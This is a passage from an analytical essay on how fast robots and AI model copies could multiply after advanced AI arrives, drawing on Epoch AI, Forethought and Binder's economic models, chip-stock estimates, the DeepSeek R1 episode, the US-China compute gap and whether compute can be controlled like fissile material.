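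The adjustment may count some of the delay twice, because makers of tanks and aircraft also had to build or convert plants, and their growth rates probably already reflect some of that time. But the reducer shortage is a good independent reason for a lower figure, and I find the study's middle range more believable than 30 million.

Production of other robots could grow faster in absolute terms. The study's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year. It also describes 100 to 200 million drones as achievable, because Ukrainian workshops raised drone output without purpose-built factories.

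### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that help make more robots. Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines that feedback in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it calls a rough research note. The note supposes that AI can do all cognitive work and describes the stages physical production might then go through.

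At first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving each of them advice. Forethought multiplies three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | A firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones |
| Better-run firms | 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
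| More manual workers | 2× | Office workers move to manual jobs |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. This looks optimistic to me. Top firms may be productive partly because they employ the best workers, in which case the first two gains overlap. Machines also limit output in many plants, and twice as many people, even with good advice, can't make ten times as many reducers on the same grinding machines.

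In the next stage, robots replace the human workers, and Forethought estimates that the number of robots doubles roughly once a year. The first of its two methods for reaching this figure compares factories' output with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. If AI managers made that capital two to four times as productive, the time would fall to between six months and a year.

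The second method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace does six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. It costs about $100,000, so it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years because new factories are needed and building them quickly is expensive. It then halves the result, assuming that AI removes the cost of human engineers and managers.

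Both methods are rough, and the note isn't entirely consistent. One appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "on the order of a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Growth then speeds up as robots get cheaper to make. Judging from other industries, Forethought expects the robot population to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The population then grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years at a constant pace. With five doublings between each increase in pace, the same growth takes seven years. Forethought bases its upper limit, doublings in days or weeks, on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days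 and rat populations in about six weeks.

The weak step in the argument is inferring speed from cost. Experience makes a product cheaper, but a factory that costs half as much doesn't necessarily open in half the time.

### A model of the whole economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, studied the same question with much better data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Together they show how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and companies reinvested everything they made.

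Growth is simple to calculate in an economy with only one product. If $100 of machines makes $70 of new machines a year, and $10 worth wears out, the stock grows by 60 percent a year. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* calculates growth for 398 American industries at once, assuming today's production methods. Output doubles in about 15 months if factories keep their present hours, and in under 11 months if they run almost continuously. Robots are a minor expense in this model. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks.

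These rates apply to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, so it would have to change first. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models that change, keeping consumption at least at today's level. It measures progress by the output of utilities, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand.

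| Assumptions | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Present working hours, no construction delay | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Continuous operation, no construction delay | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Continuous operation, half-year delay, half of output reinvested | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Even in the fastest case, therefore, energy output can't double in the first two years after full automation, but it could double within about four. The second doubling takes only about two more years, because by then the economy makes the right mix of goods.

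Doubling in four years requires growing about 19 percent a year. China's electricity output grew 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an AI engineer. The first doubling would thus be only moderately faster than growth China has achieved with human workers. The second doubling, at about 41 percent a year, would have no precedent on that scale.

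In Binder's model, about 20 million robots are in use by year four. Binder calls this broadly comparable with Epoch AI's 5 to 15 million a year, though Binder's figure is a total and Epoch AI's is a yearly rate. The starting points also differ, since Epoch AI counts years from when robots become useful enough to create a surge in demand, and Binder counts from when they can replace every worker.

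However, the model can't show whether there would be enough reducers, because its second part covers only 71 industries and groups gearboxes with other machinery. When a reader suggested that chip production would be the bottleneck, Binder acknowledged that a shortage could be hidden inside a larger sector.

The slow start also means that a rival that starts two years late faces a much smaller gap at first, because the leader's energy output less than doubles in the first two years of Binder's model. Binder writes that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production, but that is true only once output doubles every year.

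### Mines that take years

Critics object that robot factories need metal and power, and that mines and plants have long lead times (more than 16 years for the average new mine) however many robots are available. The usual reply is that a fixed delay doesn't limit the growth rate. If a mine takes three years, a country can double its robots every year and build eight times as much mining capacity in each three-year cycle as in the one before.

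An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose the economy doubles every year and its metal supply must double with it. For each mine now operating, one more must open within a year, two more the year after and four more the year after that. If mines take three years to build, builders must work on all seven at once. Suppose also that mine construction would use 1 percent of the economy's output if each mine took a year to build, and that builders spread the cost evenly over the construction time.

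| Time to build a mine | Mines under construction for each one in operation | Share of output spent on them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1% |
| 3 years | 7 | 2.3% |
| 5 years | 31 | 6.2% |
| 10 years | 1,023 | 102% |

The reply holds if mines take three or even five years to develop. It fails at ten years, because the mines would use more than the economy's entire output. The reply therefore depends on how much the 16-year average can be shortened, for example by starting with known deposits.

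It also leaves out the first cycle. A country that starts today gets no metal from its new mines for three years, and until then it can only divert metal from other uses. Construction delays also slow growth in Binder's model, where an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years lengthens the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four.

Binder estimates that after the economy had doubled several times, poorer ores would force copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to use two to three times as much equipment per tonne. This would barely change the growth rate because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

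Even a sound growth model doesn't show that anyone will build such an economy. One reader, reposting Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder expects regulation to slow the explosion but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that refused.

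### Could it go faster?

Other critics think all these estimates are too slow. Binder partly agrees, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* calls the assumption of fixed production methods too conservative. Today's factories leave room for human workers and use equipment that lasts for decades, which would make little sense if labour were nearly free and capital doubled every year.

The AI engineer's essay argues more broadly that much specialised equipment is expensive because skilled people design and make it in small numbers. Its example is hospital MRI scanners, which can cost more than $1 million. If AI supplied that skill for almost nothing, such equipment could become much cheaper and more plentiful.

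Some readers of Forethought's note expect superintelligent AI to move quickly to nanotechnology or engineered organisms and make little use of clumsy metal robots. They also object to treating fruit flies as a limit on speed, because evolution does not necessarily produce the fastest possible design.

Energy is the main physical counterargument. A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it, so an economy powered by today's panels couldn't grow much faster than 100 percent a year without using less energy for each product. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* examines how much shorter this time could become with better technology. Some plants double their mass in days, so physics allows much faster growth than today's panels do.

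These arguments are strongest for the later doublings. In the first few years, even a very capable AI would have to build its machines with existing tools and plants, from parts that other industries also want. To refute Epoch AI's range for 2030, a critic would need to show that some new method of production requires very little of those tools, plants and parts.

### Targets and deliveries

Robot makers' own forecasts give a more immediate check.

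| Maker | Target | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 5,000 robots in 2025 | Probably missed |
| Tesla | First production line started before the end of 2026 | Early production by October 2026 |
| Tesla | More than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |
| Agility | 10,000 a year from its factory, with no date given | 150 to 500 a year |
| UBTech | 2,000 to 3,000 factory robots in 2026, later raised to 5,000 | 921 full-size humanoids in the first half |

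The first two targets come from TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. Tesla makes most of its robots for its own testing and data collection, and the ones in its factories do specific tasks under supervision. In October, Musk estimated that deliveries to outside customers would begin around the end of 2027, after further work on the hands, durability and AI.

UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, could still meet its target. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) puts UBTech's share of third-quarter shipments at 19.8 percent, or roughly 3,200 robots. But that count includes a new model for reception work, and the target covers only the factory series.

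Industry totals are harder to check than any one company's, because research firms count different things. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 humanoids worldwide, Counterpoint gives over 22,000, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports IDC's count of nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry report counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Estimates for 2025 differ too. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, including 4,200 from Unitree, but Unitree's prospectus puts its sales at 5,215.

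Counterpoint's figures are the easiest to compare with Epoch AI's, since they imply the same total of about 16,000 robots for 2025. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 total. That is a doubling time of about seven months. Growth has slowed slightly from Epoch AI's doubling time of six months, but it is still faster than the nine months Epoch AI assumed for the end of 2027.

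Companies are also building robots before the software is ready, which could shorten the wait after a breakthrough. Tesla plans to make 10,000 to 20,000 robots only to practise tasks and collect data, and has already installed most of a production line meant to make a million a year. If the software became good enough in 2028, factories like that one would be held back more by the supply of parts than by construction. Parts may become harder to get outside China, which will require export licences for robot joints from December 29, 2026. Money could also run short. Modern Robotics reports that investment in Chinese humanoid companies fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October.

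## AI models: quick to copy, limited by chips

A company has to build each additional robot, but it can copy a trained AI model in minutes because the model is a file of numbers called parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion of them. SemiAnalysis benchmarks a version that stores each parameter in 4 bits, which makes the file about 800 GB. A 10-gigabit connection can send that in about 11 minutes.

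Running the copy requires accelerators with enough memory to hold its parameters. At 800 GB, the parameters fill most of the memory of three Nvidia B300s before the model processes any input. An advance in AI could therefore reach every data centre within a day, but the number of copies running would depend on how many accelerators already existed.

### Discovering, training and running

AI companies need compute to discover a method, to train a model with it, and to run the model for users.

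Researchers can discover a new method without using unusual amounts of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much compute and data as earlier researchers had. But searching for methods at a leading company now takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A follower who learns which experiments worked can skip many of them.

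Training happens once per model. The largest run known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second at the precision often used for training, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. The largest known data centre in November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. It could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days:

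5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.5 million × 4 × 10¹⁴) = about 830,000 seconds

Older models are even quicker to reproduce. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) wrote that the largest site in December 2025 could do that many each month, and expected a Microsoft site to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

Running a model uses compute for as long as people use it. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between running models and research, which includes training.

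### How many copies could run at once?

Suppose a company finds a training method overnight that makes its model far more useful, and the new model is no harder to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro. A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows roughly how many copies existing chips could support. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents, which are models that work through programming tasks by themselves, and adds more agents until the system becomes too slow. NVIDIA reports that, at 30 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, one of its GB300 accelerators can serve 57.5 agents at once and one H200 only 1.4. Each agent counts here as a running copy, although many agents share one set of parameters in memory.

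Analysts measure the stock of chips in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. An H200 counts as one and a GB300 as about 2.5, so a GB300 runs 23 copies per H100-equivalent.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Copies if all were H200s | Copies if all were GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 2.4 million | 40 million |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 2.1 million | 35 million |
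| World, in operation at end of 2025 | 16 million | 22 million | 370 million |

The world figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips come into use about three months after they are sold. A six-month delay would lower the figure to 12 million.

If OpenAI's computing power were split evenly between the two types of chip, the company could run about 21 million copies of a model. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 88 million people with 40-hour weeks.

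The table can be checked against OpenAI's electricity supply. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data centre capacity, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. That leaves 950 MW for the chips. At NVIDIA's figures of 2,600 and 61,400 agents per megawatt, this could run 2.5 million to 58 million copies. The upper end is higher than the table's partly because the benchmark uses the power chips actually draw, which is below their rated power.

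The gap between the two chips may be exaggerated. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while the testers set up the H200. It also lists the slowest speed target as 20 tokens a second, while NVIDIA's page lists 30. A larger model would reduce every number, and one that needed ten times as much computing per token would leave OpenAI with about 2 million copies.

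None of these chips would be idle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found demand for tokens growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. To run the new model, a company would have to take chips from older models or research, or rent more. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. The five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a company with a much better model could outbid many other users.

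After that, growth depends on new chips and better use of the old ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. It might take days to make the first 21 million copies, but at the faster rate, reaching 97 million would take another year.

### Forecasts of training compute

Forecasters have used material limits to estimate how large training runs can get. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones (twofold) or genome sequencing (3.3-fold) grew at their peaks. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030.

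| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, central estimate |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The lowest of these sets the overall limit, as with component ceilings. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 10,000 times as much compute as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The study's ranges were wide, with the one for chips running from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for training.

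The fourth constraint exists because training updates a model one step at a time. If each update takes at least a second, a 100-day run can have no more than 8.6 million updates, however many chips the company uses. Putting more data into each update helps up to a point. Spreading an update over more chips also means moving more data between them. Epoch AI's later paper *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that this data movement becomes a problem beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 figure, unless companies greatly increase the data in each update.

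Training runs are hard to compare with the forecast because companies now publish little about them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, fivefold growth would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029, and fourfold growth late that year. At either rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP should have appeared around the end of 2025, but by mid-2026 nobody outside the companies knew of one. Either companies kept such runs secret, growth slowed, or Grok 4 was ahead of the trend. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will pass 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, but secrecy could make the question hard to settle.

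The stock of AI chips is easier to check, and it has grown quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's later estimates imply a smaller stock of about 7 million at the end of 2024, which then tripled to 20 million in 2025. From there, growth of only 2.2-fold a year would be enough to reach 100 million by the end of 2027.

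The world therefore has, or soon will have, enough chips for the 2030 run. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed for Grok 4, all the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 could do about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, and Grok 4 used about a four-hundredth of that. Gathering enough chips for a single run is harder, because finishing the 2030 run in 200 days would take 29 million H100-equivalents, nearly eight times what Meta's planned Hyperion site should have in January 2028. The developer would have to link many sites, each with its own power supply.

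*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* predicted that power would run short first and chips second. By late 2026, chips were limiting the industry as a whole more than power was, but the forecast was about a single training run in 2030 and could still prove right.

Money may slow growth before either does. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world's total tripled, so its share has grown. If two leading companies together have 20 percent of the world's compute, and theirs keeps quadrupling while the total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow no faster than chip production. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance as the year before, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year to keep production growing fourfold. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks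 this is feasible only if AI has already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. In its 2025 follow-up, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI still judged that scaling would probably last through 2030.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek, then little known outside the field, released a model called R1 on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download it. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had been previewed four months earlier, on several mathematics and coding tests. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

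American export controls had led many people to expect a larger gap. The apparent cost surprised them even more. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1, described training on 2,048 Nvidia H800s and gave a cost based on an assumed rental price:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure covered only V3's final training run, though many readers took it as the cost of matching OpenAI. The report stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out staff and the purchase of the chips, which at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, most of which it would have needed for experiments and for serving users. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a figure of $294,000 for R1, which was also easy to misread because it covered only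 the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

V3 still took only an eleventh as many chip-hours as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million H100-hours, partly because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that costs had been falling at about this pace for years, and that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei supports export controls and runs a competitor, but the chip-hours fit his account better than they fit a sudden collapse in costs.

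The chips should have surprised nobody, because Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower links between chips than the H100 has, and sold it there legally until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. The training run drew only 3 MW, at about 1.5 kW per chip. That is less than many factories use, so an outsider could not have spotted it.

Running R1 proved harder than training it. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for several weeks because it was short of servers. Other companies could download R1 and run it on their own servers. OpenAI alone quadrupled its computing power that year, although investors who sold Nvidia shares had assumed that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips.

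### Seven months behind with a seventh of the chips

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. A US government evaluation put the gap at about eight months in May 2026. One commenter in an online discussion of the evaluation, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, pointed out that only the US government could run some of the tests, and suspected that a Chinese evaluation would favour Chinese models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University found a difference of just 2.7 percent in performance between the two countries' top models.

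A small difference in scores can mean a lag of months, and the length of the lag depends on how it is measured. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The lag is eight months if measured from the last American model the Chinese model beats, and three months if measured from the first one that beats it. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in mid-March, which gives a lag of five and a half months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers fitting a line for this reason.

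The same problem affects comparisons of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its index of capabilities. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so an eight-point gap would normally equal nearly seven months of progress, not four. The frontier may have moved faster than usual in 2026, or the timing of releases may have made the gap in months look small. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

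The gap in chips is much larger. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share includes its own chips. Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

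A sevenfold difference in compute can produce a gap of only months because the leaders' requirements fall within reach so quickly. Suppose that both countries know the same methods, that training compute grows fivefold a year, and that better methods triple what each unit of it can achieve. The leader's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. A follower with a seventh of the compute reaches any given level later by the time it takes to grow sevenfold:

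log 7 ÷ log 15 = 0.72 years, or nearly nine months

Without the better methods, the lag would be 14 or 15 months. The threefold gain is an assumption, and no country puts all its chips into one model, so the close match with the measured gap may be luck. But the calculation shows why a forecaster can't convert a ratio of chips directly into a lag in years.

The number of copies of a model a country can run depends directly on how many chips it has. With equally good models and similar chips, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, which is consistent with a large difference in scale, though differences in price also affect revenue.

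Imported chips could change the ratio faster than Chinese factories can grow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that 3 million H200s from the United States would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the shipment would more than double its stock. The American government decided in January 2026 to allow some H200 sales, but Chinese customs officials initially blocked them, TIME reported.

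### Is compute like fissile material?

Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues think they could control AI in a similar way through computing power. They argue that large AI projects can be detected because they need big data centres, that sellers can refuse to supply chips, and that computing power can be measured. A few companies also dominate the chip supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because people can copy them.

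AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that AI has no input equivalent to enriched uranium, that chips are a weak substitute, and that better algorithms reduce the need for the most advanced chips. It adds that even one old atomic bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

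The supporters have good evidence that large sites, at least, can be detected. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images of cooling equipment, among other sources, to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computers. But V3 needed only a fiftieth of that power, and the images can't show what the chips are doing. The intelligence analysts who found the Soviet calcium order at least knew that the calcium had few uses besides making uranium metal.

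Critics are right that most AI chips have ordinary uses. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Meta also uses its accelerators to choose posts and advertisements, which took up about half of its computing in mid-2025, according to third-party estimates. A regulator therefore can't infer much about a buyer's purpose from a large shipment of accelerators. But concentrated ownership makes the chips easier to track. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

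The evidence is mixed on whether export controls can keep advanced chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's total, so the controls work poorly by the standards of nuclear safeguards, where a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb. But the smuggled chips are only about 3 percent of the world's stock, and China remains far behind in compute. AI Frontiers expects Chinese firms to replace foreign suppliers eventually, but neither Huawei's projected output nor the slow progress of Chinese lithography machines suggests that they will do so before 2030.

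Compute is harder to measure than uranium. A kilogram of uranium-235 is the same everywhere, but how much work a chip can do depends on more than its arithmetic speed. A GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H200, yet it ran 41 times as many agents in the benchmark. Memory, software and the links between chips account for the rest of the difference. Artificial Analysis saw the software for running DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after the model's release. A rule that counted only arithmetic speed would have missed much of the growth in what chips could do in 2026.

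The critics' strongest argument is that methods keep improving. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain part of the fall, but no comparable improvement has reduced the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Fixed limits on training compute go out of date because methods improve and because companies keep buying more chips. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of their own proposal, along with small specialised models that could be dangerous without much compute.

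A bomb also destroys its plutonium, whereas a model can be run repeatedly. Once someone has published a model's parameters, controls on chips can't prevent others from running it on a small scale. A server with eight H200s has enough memory for DeepSeek V4 Pro and could run about 11 agents. Running 10 million agents would take about 174,000 GB300s and roughly 500 MW of power, an operation large enough for a satellite to detect.
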